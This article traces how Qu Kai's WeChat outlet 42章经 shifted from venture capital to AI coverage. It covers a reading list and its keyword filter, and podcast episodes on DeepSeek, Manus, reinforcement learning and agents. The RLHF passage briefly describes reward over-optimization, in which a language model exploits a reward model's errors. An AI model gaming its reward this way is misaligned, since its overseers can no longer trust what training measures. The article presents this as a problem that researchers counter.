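# How Qu Kai's 42章经 moved from venture capital writing to AI coverage

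## Qu Kai and 42章经 before ChatGPT

42章经 is a Chinese media outlet for technology investors and company founders. Qu Kai (曲凯) founded it and publishes it on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. In English it goes by "The 42" or "42 Chapters", and it shares its name with a Buddhist scripture, the Sutra of Forty-Two Chapters. In its earlier years it covered venture capital. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Qu shifted the outlet's focus towards AI, and in July 2023 he added a podcast.

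ChatGPT answers questions and writes text in ordinary language. It runs on a large model, the usual Chinese term for a neural network that has learned to produce language from an enormous body of text. Later versions also produce images and sound. An agent is an AI system that uses such a model to carry out tasks, not only answer questions. It plans the steps, uses tools such as a web browser, checks the result and continues from there. The outlet's later output is mostly about large models and agents.

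The Information, an American subscription site for technology news, lists Qu as the founder of The 42 and as a subscriber since 2016. Qu was therefore reading Silicon Valley business news about six years before ChatGPT, though the date doesn't show when The 42 began. Reliable accounts of The 42's early years, readership and income are scarce.

### Publishing inside a messaging app

A WeChat public account is a publishing channel within the app, much like an email newsletter. Followers receive new articles on their phones alongside messages from friends and colleagues, and they can spread an article further by forwarding it to their group chats. A great deal of business correspondence in China also runs through chat.

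An account needs no printing press and hardly any staff, and by the mid-2010s enough people were trying to make a living from one that advising them had become a business. Sixth Tone's *News Buzz to Biz II* is an interview with one of the advisers, Xu Jun, a journalism graduate whose company, New Rank, has tracked trends on WeChat since 2014 and shares its findings with China's "content entrepreneurs", people who treat a personal publication as a business. Qu is one of these entrepreneurs, with an audience that mostly wants to invest or raise money.

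That audience had grown quickly. *山行资本* (张, 孟 and 高, 2021), a Peking University teaching case about the venture firm HIKE Capital, dates the start of Chinese venture capital to 1992, when the investment firm IDG Capital entered the country. It counts more than 4,000 active firms at the time of writing. Since 2018, according to the case, money has flowed to leading start-ups and leading investors, while an obscure firm may raise a first fund and then fail to raise a second.

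Their figures for 2020 are less stark than their prose. More than 2,000 firms raised money that year, and the 130 on a well-known industry ranking raised 275.9 billion yuan, only 23 percent of the total. Still, the average ranked firm raised more than four times as much as the average unranked one. One of the writers ran marketing and publicity at HIKE, which may explain the case's focus on brands.

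Still, the point about reputation helps explain why investors would bother with a WeChat publication. Founders with several offers choose among investors, and institutions choose which funds to put money into. An investor who has published his thinking for an audience of founders and peers presumably has a better chance with both founders and institutions than an unknown one.

### A talk on signal and noise

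42章经 also brought these people together in person. At one of its events, in about 2020, the investor Zhang Jinjian (张津剑) spoke on the signal-to-noise ratio in decision-making. Zhang had recently left the investment firm Trustbridge Partners to start his own fund, Vitalbridge, in Shanghai. HackerNoon's *Understanding Signal Versus Noise in Tech Investments and How to Leverage It* contains the talk in Chinese and English. The views are Zhang's, not Qu's, but the talk is a fair example of what 42章经 offered investors before ChatGPT.

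Zhang asked how to make decisions in a bad market. He started with the economist Fischer Black's argument that noise makes financial markets possible but also imperfect. If all investors had the same accurate information, nobody would sell what somebody else wanted to buy, and no deal would close. So a market needs noise traders, who mistake noise for information about what a company is worth and trade on it. In 2019 many of them had left the Chinese venture market, deals had become scarce, and the remaining investors felt they should be doing something. Zhang thought this was how sensible investors become noise traders, because they go looking for exclusive information and deal on it. He thought it was better to keep quiet and improve the signal-to-noise ratio, which he defined as an engineer would, as signal power divided by noise power.

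In his view, people are naturally bad at this because they say too much. He described a college roommate who declared his love to a girl in a six-page letter about his upbringing and patriotic ambitions, adding at the end that she was important too. She took it for a polite refusal and cried all night. Investors do something similar. When a colleague asks them whether to invest, a yes or no would be useful, but they list the opportunities and then a larger number of risks. If asked again, they suggest going to talk about the price.

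Zhang modelled his remedy on eyesight. The brain cannot process everything that reaches the retina, so it concentrates on one area and neglects the edges, which is why a person can see a whole book but read only a line of it. A driver picks out a red stop sign at once because driving school has taught him what a warning looks like. Zhang called this the attention mechanism. Applied to investment, it combines two ways of choosing companies. An investor can compare them and look for differences, or he can learn from many past cases what the good ones have in common. Zhang called the first deduction, or "bottom-up", and the second induction, or "top-down" (textbooks usually pair these words the other way round), and he wanted the second to guide the first.

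Comparison alone works well enough when the choices are few. Someone choosing among three decorators should meet all three. Even then, a seller can exploit the habit of comparing. Zhang's example was *The Economist*, which offered a digital subscription for $59, a print one for $125, and both together for $125. Nobody has a reason to take print alone, but listing it makes the bundle look like a bargain. When the choices are many, comparison fails. A patient who must pick one of a hundred top doctors could spend two years meeting them and be no better able to choose.

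Zhang's short history of Chinese venture capital follows from this. In 2012 there were few companies worth considering and few financial advisers, the intermediaries who introduce start-ups to investors. An investor who knew one adviser knew everything that was going on, and when investors met at the end of the year, they had all seen the same companies. Their job was mostly finding companies. By 2020 no investor could see them all. One who happened to see several bad companies in a row declared that innovation was over, while another who found a good company on the third try announced that spring had come.

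Firms responded by hiring. They split the market by sector, put someone in charge of each, and had these leaders debate what to buy. Zhang thought this made matters worse, because the leaders were each comparing different things and every extra layer of staff added noise. As a counterexample, he cited the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark, which still had only partners and analysts.

Speaking at a media company's event, Zhang proposed deciding in advance which features matter and ignoring the rest. A company that has chosen quality over growth, for example, can treat a fast-growing rival's funding announcements as noise. The feature he valued most in founders was vitality, by which he meant the capacity to know oneself, to endure and to keep developing. He said that experience accumulates and skills can be bought, but vitality is inborn. He explained that his fund, Vitalbridge, takes its name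 from the idea.

Zhang's argument depends on picking the right features, but he offered no way to tell a trait that makes founders succeed from one that people notice only after they have succeeded. Vitality seems especially likely to be noticed only in hindsight. He also didn't show that investors who choose as he recommends earn more than others. He had just opened a fund when he assured a discouraged audience that the opportunities were still there, so he may have had a financial interest in saying so.

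He based this view on technology and population. Electricity took about 40 years to spread through American households and the mobile phone about 20, so he expected the next inventions to arrive even faster. The number of people born in China between 1980 and 1995 roughly equaled the population of the United States, and this generation of only children had developed its own consumer tastes. By his figures, 33.7 percent of China's people still worked in farming, forestry and livestock, compared with 3.2 percent in the United States and 3.7 percent in Japan. He argued that many of these Chinese workers would have to move into other work over the next 20 years, and he asked which technology companies stood to benefit.

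So Zhang had in mind companies that sell to Chinese consumers. He mentioned AI once, between 5G and blockchain in a list of technologies he expected to take off in the coming decade. He didn't name any AI company or describe any AI product.

"Attention mechanism" is also a technical term in machine learning. In 2017, researchers at Google had made attention central to the transformer, the design later used for ChatGPT's model. Zhang took the phrase from human vision. He said that computers, having unlimited computing power, analyse the whole scene, while a person focuses on part of it. In 2020, a room of technology investors could spend an evening discussing attention without thinking about software.

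This is only one talk with one guest, and 42章经 may well have discussed AI elsewhere in those years. But the talk gives the later change a definite starting point.

### What founders and investors were reading

Besides Fischer Black and Benchmark, Zhang cited a dictionary definition of vitality and the Daoist sage Laozi's saying that learning adds something every day while the Way takes something away. He closed with a maxim about returning to a plain life and thinking about the essence of things, which he credited to 42章经 itself.

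Such mixtures are common in Chinese technology circles. In *The China Tech Canon*, the writer Afra Wang describes founders who read American business books, Mao Zedong and the Chinese classics without seeing a contradiction. They use Mao mainly as a guide to organisation. The shopping company PDD turned his strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside into a plan to win smaller cities before big ones. The influence of the classics is less visible, but Wang thinks they still govern how Chinese companies understand hierarchy and authority.

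The American books have the most declared admirers. Lei Jun, who later founded the electronics company Xiaomi, was a student in Wuhan in 1987 when he read *Fire in the Valley*, a history of the early personal-computer makers, and by his own account he hardly slept for days. Wang Xing, founder of the delivery company Meituan, regularly recommends *Zero to One* by the investor Peter Thiel and likes to ask people Thiel's favourite question: what important truth do very few people agree with you on? Zhang Xiaolong created WeChat, the app through which Qu's publication reaches its readers. He told his product managers that their knowledge was incomplete until they had read *Out of Control* by Kevin Kelly, a founder of the magazine *Wired*.

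Wang also notes that Chinese publishers may open a translated book with four or five forewords by well-known people. Lei Jun and Zhang Xiaolong both wrote one for James Gleick's history of information. She sees the forewords as a bid to join the same conversation as Steve Jobs. The interest is mostly one-sided, and Wang quotes a host of the American podcast *Bg2* who says that every founder and venture investor in China "studies the West to a nauseating degree" and that the West does nothing of the kind in return.

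It is harder to say how much the reading changed what anyone did. Wang's examples are the most famous founders in the country, and praising Thiel in public is partly a way to look like a certain sort of founder. She treats Meituan's patient climb to dominance as an application of Thiel's theory of monopoly. The strategy fits the book, but a delivery company in a crowded market might have arrived at it without reading him. Her examples are better evidence of a reading habit and of the prestige of American texts.

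Investors had the habit too, and some translated posts themselves. In March 2016 Dai Mi (戴汨), a founding partner of the Chinese venture firm Joy Capital, published a Chinese version of a post by the American investor Mike Maples on the technology news site 36Kr. In *发现属于你的商业秘密* ("Discover your own business secret"), Maples (2016) argues that the biggest breakthroughs come from insights that go against conventional wisdom. The slogan at the top of the piece is "non-consensus and right". Being right is not enough for an investor, because a company's price has already gone up once everybody agrees about it.

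Dai added in a note that many people had read *Zero to One* without knowing how much Thiel owed to the French philosopher René Girard, who held that people want what they see others wanting. Zhang Jinjian made a similar point to the 42章经 audience about four years later, when he blamed comparison for most of the noise in people's decisions and for the peer pressure in their lives. Maples tells founders to look for secrets, by which he means insights into how the world works. This only appears to conflict with Zhang's warning to investors against exclusive information, because Zhang was thinking of tips.

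Translating could also bring an investor into contact with founders. Dai put his email address and WeChat name beside his byline, so a founder who liked the argument could write to him. He left much of the English above the Chinese so that readers could compare the two.

The younger founders who went into AI kept up the reading. Yang Zhilin, of the large-model company Moonshot AI, says *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, shaped his thinking about language models. Choosing and explaining foreign writing was an obvious service for a publisher with readers like these, and after ChatGPT, 42章经 offered it explicitly in its *AI Reading List*, a guide to more than 70 overseas sources.

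## New formats after ChatGPT, 2023 and 2024

By the summer of 2023, many Chinese companies had answered ChatGPT with their own large models. Lin Zhijia (林志佳, 2023) criticized them in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, an article for the Chinese technology site TMTPost. It opens with the complaint that the Chinese models were all much alike and had not got past launch events, while only OpenAI had turned general AI into a business. The headline accuses Chinese companies of building their models in PowerPoint.

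The technology plainly worked, but 42章经's readers could not easily tell which Chinese company would make money from it. Qu started his podcast five weeks after Lin's article appeared.

An episode title from about December 2023 mentions AI alongside the economy, and by some point in 2024, probably the spring, 42章经 had a product with AI in its name. The outlet had turned to AI by then, but it is harder to say when the shift began.

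### A podcast about people

The podcast began on 29 July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, so it has no episodes from before ChatGPT to compare with later ones. Unlike the outlet, it did not change subject.

Qu begins the programme's description with his childhood, when he disliked spending money but would pay a hundred yuan or so to treat an interesting person to a meal and think he had come out ahead. Later, when he came across a stranger he liked on a social network such as Renren or Douban, he would spend an afternoon reading everything that person had written, shared or saved. Once he was working, he talked to investors and founders every day, and people in his trade often asked each other whether they had met anyone interesting lately.

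The podcast is meant to introduce listeners to such people. Qu promises to talk only with smart, interesting people who think for themselves and will share their thoughts frankly. He would consider an episode worthwhile if the listener came away wanting to know the guest. He does not mention AI.

The description's focus on interesting people reflects how an early-stage investor thinks. A young company has few results to examine, so the investor examines the founder, as Zhang Jinjian did when he looked for vitality. The description is also practical because it fits whatever field those people work in. Qu was still using it in April 2025, when his three newest episodes were all about AI.

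Unlike Qu, Koji Yang Yuancheng (杨远骋) built his podcast's description around AI. He started the Chinese podcast Crossing on 24 January 2024, six months after Qu started his. The description on Pod Engine's *十字路口Crossing* page begins with the claim that AI is changing every industry. Yang wants to find, interview and bring together the "active doers" of the AI era. He takes his title from Steve Jobs, who placed Apple at the crossroads of technology and the humanities.

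By 2025 AI was an established subject for Chinese podcasts. *对话的力量* ("The Power of Dialogue"; Li Mengying and colleagues, 2025) covers it as one of three case studies, alongside the American election and a reality show about troubled marriages. The report was written at Fudan University with support from staff of Xiaoyuzhou, the podcast app that carries Qu's episodes.

### The Human Museum

Qu's episode notes include a running joke about his interest in people. Under the heading "Human Museum" (人类博物馆), they list him as the tour guide and each guest as a numbered treasure. A section called "Time Machine" lists the subjects and the minute at which each one starts, so a listener can skip to a question. The notes may also link to papers or earlier episodes. They close with credits titled "The gang that made this happen", which in spring 2025 named two producers, one of whom also edited the sound.

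Each person keeps the same number. Mo Jielin (莫傑麟), who has long worked in family offices, firms that manage the wealth of a single family, was still no. 9 when he returned in March 2025. The AI researcher Wu Yi (吴翼), a guest that April, is no. 32. The numbers reach 48 in notes from 2026, which the aggregator traeai reproduces in English.

If Qu numbers guests in order of arrival, the numbers give a rough idea of his pace. Mo's earlier conversation seems to date from 2 December 2023, because the episode's identifier on Xiaoyuzhou begins with what looks like a timestamp for that day. Nine guests in a little over four months is about two a month. Another 23 guests followed in the sixteen months before Wu's episode, or roughly three every two months. That is slower than Crossing, a weekly show that had reached 139 episodes by November 2026. However, Qu may also have recorded episodes with returning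 guests, which this count would miss.

The title of Mo's 2023 episode is a question about why "we" are becoming optimistic, followed by a list of subjects: the open and hidden threads of economic development, AI, and best practice. Qu and Mo returned to the two threads in a 2025 episode, whose notes equate the hidden thread with the macroeconomic environment and the open one with trends in particular industries.

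AI came into the programme here as part of a conversation about the economy, with a guest who manages money. Zhang had mentioned AI only in passing, but it is the only technology named in this title. The mood had also changed since Zhang's talk, and Qu and Mo were already asking where their optimism came from.

### What 42章经 told investors to read

The *AI Reading List* tells readers whether 72 overseas sources, including Paul Graham's and Sam Altman's blogs, are worth their time. 42章经 made it with three software services, Tidyread, Podwise and BibiGPT. Tidyread hosts the list and sends subscribers a free daily briefing of translated and summarised posts. Podwise and BibiGPT summarise recordings, and their names appear beside sixteen of the entries, all podcasts or video channels. The page links to an original post by 42章经, so the list probably began as an article that Tidyread turned into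 a subscription.

The slogan describes the list as overseas AI sources that top investors are all reading. Nothing on the page shows that top investors read them, and "AI sources" overstates the list's focus on AI. Only about a third of the entries mention AI in their name or description, even counting mentions of a writer's employer, such as OpenAI. Most of the others are venture capitalists' blogs, podcasts about companies and investing, and newsletters on products and growth. Investors could have read many of these for the same reasons before ChatGPT.

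Most entries come with a verdict of a line or two, and many are unfavorable. The compilers describe the venture firm Greylock's posts as mostly about AI and of average quality. They call Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures one of the originals, but say his blog, AVC, has turned into personal musings and is unlikely to offer anything good. They consider Lenny's Newsletter a standard work on products and growth, with "very few" insights but plenty of usable methods. They find Reid Hoffman's podcast on how AI will change each industry usually thin, though he still gets a good guest now and then.

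The reading list is also unflattering about Kevin Kelly, whose *Out of Control* the creator of WeChat greatly admired. It describes his blog as covering philosophy, life, technology, society "and chicken soup", which is Chinese slang for uplifting platitudes.

The compilers rate people who publish seldom more highly. They say that Sequoia Capital rarely posts but its quality is beyond question, and that the investment firm Coatue posts just as rarely and every piece is a hit. Heartcore, a European venture firm, sends a newsletter only every month or two, and they call the articles it recommends excellent. They find Tomasz Tunguz, who posts often, uneven, and say the engineer Matt Rickard was too when he wrote quickly. 42章经 was now judging other publications by something like Zhang Jinjian's signal-to-noise ratio.

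The sources on AI vary widely. SemiAnalysis covers the chip industry in what the compilers call hard-core detail, Lilian Weng writes technical essays from inside OpenAI, and Matt Wolfe makes a weekly half-hour video of AI news for people with no technical background. In several verdicts, the compilers single out writing on how an AI start-up can keep competitors away, a question that concerns investors. They recommend Hunter Walk of the venture firm Homebrew for his many recent pieces on it.

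Some entries were prepared less carefully than others. Four have only the programme's own English publicity text, cut off mid-sentence. One entry describes the investor David Sacks as the founder of Craft Ventures, while another describes him as a limited partner in it, someone who puts money into the fund. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel appears in two entries. One calls him "a little Lex", after the podcaster Lex Fridman, and the other says little more than that his podcast is influential.

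Subscribers to the briefing get only short summaries of these writers' posts. The instructions for the language model that summarises the posts begin by stating that the model has run steadily for three thousand years and is highly regarded. For a text of more than 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 English words, since a token is a word or part of a word), the model must produce a one-sentence abstract, a summary of no more than 500 Chinese characters, and a set of core opinions of no more than 100 characters each. Someone who reads only the briefing cannot check the model's translation against the original, as readers of Dai Mi's bilingual translation can, and will miss whatever led the compilers to describe the blog Reaction Wheel as worth reading slowly.

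### How the AI filter works

Tidyread collects new posts through RSS, a standard format in which a website publishes the title of each post and usually a short extract. A filter then selects posts for the briefing using only the title and extract. It is set to "Apply For All", so it covers Fred Wilson's blog as well as Lilian Weng's.

A post passes the filter if its title or extract contains any of 32 names and abbreviations, such as AI, LLM, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or any of 21 phrases, such as "machine learning" and "prompt engineering". The names and abbreviations must be whole words with the right capitals, so an article about a rag doesn't match RAG, a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Capitals don't matter for the phrases. If no keyword matches, a post can still pass, because the filter also compares the extract with the prompt "talk about artificial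 intelligence", presumably using a language model.

Suppose Fred Wilson writes a post called "What I Use ChatGPT For". The title contains ChatGPT, one of the 32 names, which is enough for the post to go into the briefing. The next day he writes "Snow in Brooklyn", and the extract is about clearing his front steps. Neither the title nor the extract contains a keyword or has anything to do with AI, so the filter drops the post.

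If he writes about Gemini, the cryptocurrency exchange, the post gets through by accident because Google's AI model has the same name. Because "or" joins all the conditions, the prompt can only add posts that the keywords missed, not remove ones they let in.

The filter could miss a post that the list itself recommends. In the entry for Maithra Raghu, who co-founded the company Samaya AI, the compilers mention a very popular piece called "Does One Large Model Rule Them All". Its subject closely matches the interests of an AI investor, but its title contains none of the 53 terms. The keywords include "LLM" but not "large model" or "large language model", so whether the piece reached a subscriber would depend on the extract.

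The filter also conflicts with some of the verdicts. The compilers say that Taylor Pearson, of the hedge fund Mutiny, does not write about AI or technology, and they recommend him for his older essays on history, philosophy and ways of thinking. They also like Morgan Housel's short pieces on how to live. The filter would drop nearly all writing of this kind, so the people who chose these writers may not have designed it. Tidyread may have made it for any customer who wanted AI news. The keywords also suggest this, because "federated learning" and XLNet, a language model from 2019, sound more like entries in a machine learning glossary than an investor's interests.

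The list most likely dates from the spring of 2024. The filter's keywords include Gemma, a family of models that Google released in February 2024, so the filter in its present form cannot be older than that. The compilers describe Lilian Weng as working at OpenAI, which she left in November 2024. They also say that the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner had "recently" launched their podcast *Bg2*, which began around the start of 2024. However, the compilers could have written some verdicts earlier and added the filter afterwards.

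The keywords soon became outdated. The lists include "agents" only in the phrase "autonomous agents", and they name OpenAI, Anthropic and several of Google's models but no Chinese company or model. A year later, a headline that mentioned only the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and its agents would have failed every keyword test on the title.

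## DeepSeek, reinforcement learning and agents: the conversations of 2025

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its large model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models at hard mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. A week later the American chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, because investors feared AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed.

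That spring Qu published three episodes, two weeks apart, on what followed. He discussed shares with Mo Jielin, reinforcement learning (RL) with the researcher Wu Yi, and agents with the founder Wang Wenfeng. DeepSeek had trained R1 using RL, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

### Shares after DeepSeek

Qu was in the United States again for the episode of 22 March. He writes in the episode notes that many people there had begun to believe in "rising in the East, setting in the West", a phrase investors applied to Chinese and American shares. He invited Mo back to explain what had changed in the secondary market, where investors trade the shares of listed companies.

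Before R1, Chinese technology shares were cheap partly because investors doubted the prospects of Chinese AI, and American ones were expensive partly because investors expected the American lead to last. A Chinese model that nearly matched the American ones gave investors reason to question both prices. Qu's time-stamped list includes the view that people had underestimated Chinese AI too much, though he doesn't attribute the views in the list to either man.

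Qu and Mo summed up the secondary market as expectation plus trend. Their example of expectation was Alibaba, which had promised in February to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. Spending on that scale normally worries shareholders, yet Alibaba's shares jumped. Qu and Mo thought China in 2025 was repeating what had happened in the United States in 2023 and 2024, when investors rewarded technology giants for buying chips. They named Tencent as the biggest beneficiary of DeepSeek. Tencent had not made R1, but it owns WeChat and could offer a free model to more than a billion users.

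They thought the wider economy was steady and improving, and they expected AI, small specialised manufacturers and consumer companies all to grow at the same time.

The story's claim about China held up better than its claim about the United States. American shares fell steeply in early April after President Trump announced new tariffs, but returned to record highs by the end of June. Chinese shares rose further. In July 2026, *獵手解構中國 AI 資產重估* ("The Hunter takes apart the revaluation of Chinese AI assets"), from 168X, put the mainland market at a ten-year high. Its guest, a Shanghai investor who goes by Hunter, saw a bull market only in AI hardware. If he is right, the broad growth that Qu and Mo expected did not happen. He specialises in hardware shares, though, which may incline him to this view.

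Qu and Mo also asked whether American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China would still be a problem. R1 had made the restrictions look weak, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo and never money. Building a good model with scarce chips proves that engineers can economise, but it doesn't show what they would have done with more. China has kept trying to replace the foreign supply. The Information has since reported that it is mass-producing its own DUV tools, machines that print circuits with deep ultraviolet light, although makers of the most advanced chips use a newer kind. According to 168X, the state's chip fund has also led an investment of about 50 billion yuan in DeepSeek.

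Qu writes that for two years many people had been saying the most profitable way to take part in the AI boom was to trade shares. This was awkward for venture investors, who may wait ten years to get their money back from a start-up, while anyone with a brokerage account could have bought Nvidia. Qu questioned the claim, and the conversation gave some reasons to doubt it. Competition among traders was getting fiercer, consensus formed and played out faster than before, and violent swings might become normal. Mike Maples's advice to be right before everyone agrees is harder to follow when a consensus forms within days.

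The swings continued. According to 168X, chip shares fell across the board in early July 2026 on news that Meta planned to sell its spare computing power. That is a reason to expect shares to be volatile, but it doesn't settle whether they return more than start-ups.

### Manus

Manus is an agent that works through a web browser. A Chinese team released it in early March 2025, and within days people outside China were arguing about it too. In *Manus*, an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk, host Jordan Schneider and three guests discussed what the product was and wasn't, and who would be liable for an agent's mistakes.

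By 22 March Qu and Mo were asking why opinion had turned so sharply against Manus, which they considered the most typical Chinese-style AI product. Its early users needed invitation codes, which other people resold at high prices, and many who got in complained of crashes and errors. One user found that Manus ran on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, and critics dismissed Manus as a wrapper around somebody else's technology.

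The critics were right about Manus's technology, but its business still grew. Benchmark, the firm Zhang Jinjian had praised for its small staff, invested within weeks. At the end of 2025, the podcast What's Next|科技早知道 discussed Manus as a company with $100 million in annual recurring revenue (subscription income at the current yearly rate).

Qu and Mo suggested that future AI products might have to launch abroad first and then try to win the Chinese market. The Information described several companies that were launching abroad. Genspark, Lovart, Flowith and Fellou, all agents from Chinese founders, targeted the American market and ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

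Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and gave up its plans for a Chinese version, and Meta then bought it. In another podcast's notes, which traeai reproduces, the speakers describe the purchase as complete, then mention foreign press reports that Meta was willing to undo it. They contrast two extreme views of the affair, one treating it as ordinary business and the other as a contest between great powers. Qu and Mo had discussed launching abroad as a matter of marketing, but the sale of Manus raised the question of which country a start-up belongs to.

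### How reinforcement learning works

Wu Yi, the guest of 5 April, is an assistant professor at Tsinghua University and chief scientist of the reinforcement learning (RL) laboratory at Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay. He used to do research at OpenAI. In his introduction to the episode, Qu wrote that larger models and more text were bringing smaller gains in pre-training, a model's initial stage of learning from text, and that RL had taken over as the source of progress. He also wrote that investors favoured agent teams who could do RL, but admitted that many people, himself included, had no clear idea what RL was.

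In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. Dam's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning and Recent Advances in Agentic AI*, list the parts. For an agent that has to book a train ticket online, the state is the current web page, the actions are clicks and typing, and the reward is 1 if it gets the ticket and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

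The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of all future rewards. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a ticket five steps away is worth 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, and a ticket ten steps away only 0.35, so the agent learns to take the shorter route. During training, the agent tries the task many times, and the algorithm makes actions from the better attempts more likely and those from the worse attempts less likely.

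This differs from supervised learning, where every example comes with the right answer. The booking agent may click thirty times before it gets any feedback on whether it succeeded, and it must then work out which clicks mattered.

In a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Wu's account of how the two fields met starts with InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned only to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI first paid people to write good answers and trained the model to imitate those answers. Then the model wrote several answers to the same request, and people ranked them.

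OpenAI used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score each answer. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73 percent. OpenAI then used RL to adjust the language model to write answers with high scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

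RLHF predates this work, although Qu's outline describes RLHF as growing out of it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF in 2017 to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

A reward model makes mistakes, and training a language model to maximize its scores will exploit them. Lambert lists this over-optimization among the practical problems in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, part of a course on RLHF. To counter it, OpenAI subtracted a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old model's.

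The next stage in Wu's account came from a demand for "slow thinking", in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Human raters can tell which of two replies is more helpful, but they judge long calculations slowly and unreliably. In mathematics, a program can instead compare the final answer with the correct one.

DeepSeek did this with R1, using a method in which the model writes a group of answers to one problem and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes every token of the right answer more probable, including any false starts and corrections. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned from such rewards without first imitating worked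 solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of Large Language Models*, Hao, Chen and colleagues treat RL as essential both for improving reasoning and for bringing models closer to human preferences.

### Exploring before settling on a goal

Qu writes that as he and Wu talked, they came to see life as a process of RL, but without the explicit reward function that RL has. He credits Wu with the advice that people should first interact with an uncertain world in a "maximum-entropy" way to find their own reward function, and then use it to improve their lives.

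Maximum-entropy RL is a standard variant of reinforcement learning in which the learner maximises the expected sum of r + αH, where r is the reward, H is the entropy of its policy and α sets the weight of entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices and is calculated as H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the probabilities p of the available actions.

A graduate who divides her time between a laboratory and a start-up might so far value the laboratory at 1 and the start-up at 0, with α set to 1. If she always chooses the laboratory, she gets a reward of 1 and no entropy, for a total of 1. If she tosses a coin, she gets an average reward of 0.5 plus an entropy of 0.69, for a total of 1.19. The best policy is to choose the laboratory 73 percent of the time, which gives 1.31. As she grows surer of her values, she can lower α. At 0.25, the best policy is to choose the laboratory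 98 percent of the time.

The mathematics favours variety while estimates are rough. The episode's references include a paper Wu especially likes, on rewarding a learner for behaving differently from its earlier selves so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre habit. But the formula needs the rewards of 1 and 0 to begin with. Without them, only the entropy would remain, and the graduate would keep choosing between the jobs at random. The advice works better as an analogy, because she tries both jobs to find out what she values, and no equation can work that out for her. Unlike her, a simulated learner can also start again after a bad month.

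Wu seems to run his research group in the same spirit. According to KrASIA's *What will define AI?*, he encourages his team to move quickly, iterate often and not fear failure.

### Wu's views of the industry

Wu's formula for intelligence is the large language model times RL, where the model supplies understanding and RL supplies decisions. He uses multiplication figuratively to express his view that each is useless without the other, since a product is zero if either factor is zero. For example, a booking agent that cannot read the page will never find a ticket by trial and error, however many rewards are offered.

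He divided RL for language models into three branches, led by DeepSeek in generalisation, Anthropic in code and OpenAI in agents. He thought the field was still at an early stage and might split further. The division made sense that spring, when OpenAI had just released agents for web research and browsing, but it did not last. In May 2025 OpenAI released Codex, a programming agent trained with RL on coding tasks, and Anthropic's coding tools were becoming agents too.

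Two weeks after Qu and Mo discussed the rising East, the conversation with Wu included the more sober point that there was still a clear gap in RL between China and other countries.

Wu said that infrastructure matters far more than data for doing RL well, and data more than algorithms. One reason may be that slow answers can leave chips idle. If a model writes 64 answers and 63 of them take one minute while the last takes ten, a system that waits for the whole batch leaves most of its chips idle for nine minutes. In a talk that December, *Effectively Scaling Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Wu (2025) presented AReaL, a fully asynchronous system that keeps generating answers during training. The drawback is that some answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

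His group develops AReaL with Ant, so his ranking also favours their own work. Qu's notes promote its new release, AReaL-boba, and report that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.9 on the 2024 AIME. Ant Open Source's *In RL we trust* (2025) adds a score of 48.3 on the 2025 contest and a training speed 1.5 times that of the previous version. It also reports that a 32-billion-parameter model roughly equalled Alibaba's QwQ-32B after training on only 200 samples. This could mean that data matters little, or that choosing the right samples matters a lot.

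In April 2025, 61.9 was an excellent result for a small, open model, but that August OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 94.6 percent of the 2025 problems without tools.

Wu's ranking has held up better. In his December talk he added a third stage to his history, after RLHF and reasoning: RL for agents, in which the model learns from whole tasks such as a long web search. This training needs realistic environments to practise in and a reliable way to score the results. By July 2026, more than 25 start-ups were building simulated environments and scoring systems, according to traeai's *什么是 RL* ("What is RL"). These environments are partly infrastructure and partly data, so the boom supports Wu's low opinion of algorithms more clearly than it supports the order in which he ranked infrastructure and data.

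Qu's claim about agent teams is harder to defend as a guide to success. Investors may well have been betting on teams that could do RL, but the developers of Manus, a widely discussed Chinese agent, chose to build on other companies' models and concentrate on what information they gave those models. Qu did ask Wu whether a team making an agent really needed somebody who understood RL.

### What counts as an agent

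The guest on 19 April was Wang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive of Sheet0, whose agent collects data from the web and arranges it in a table. He and Qu discussed what an agent is, how current agents differ from earlier ones, and how function calling and AI coding relate to them.

People disagreed about the definition of "agent" because companies were applying the word to almost everything. tw93.fun's *You Don't Know AI Agents* (2026) repeats Anthropic's distinction between a workflow, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, and an agent, in which the model decides the next step as it goes.

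Suppose an investor wants a table of 200 start-ups with their founders and latest funding. In a workflow, the program opens each company's site, copies its "About" page and uses a model to extract the founders' names. If a company has no "About" page, its row stays empty unless the programmer foresaw the problem. An agent would try a news search instead. But it might pick a different company with the same name, so agents need more checking.

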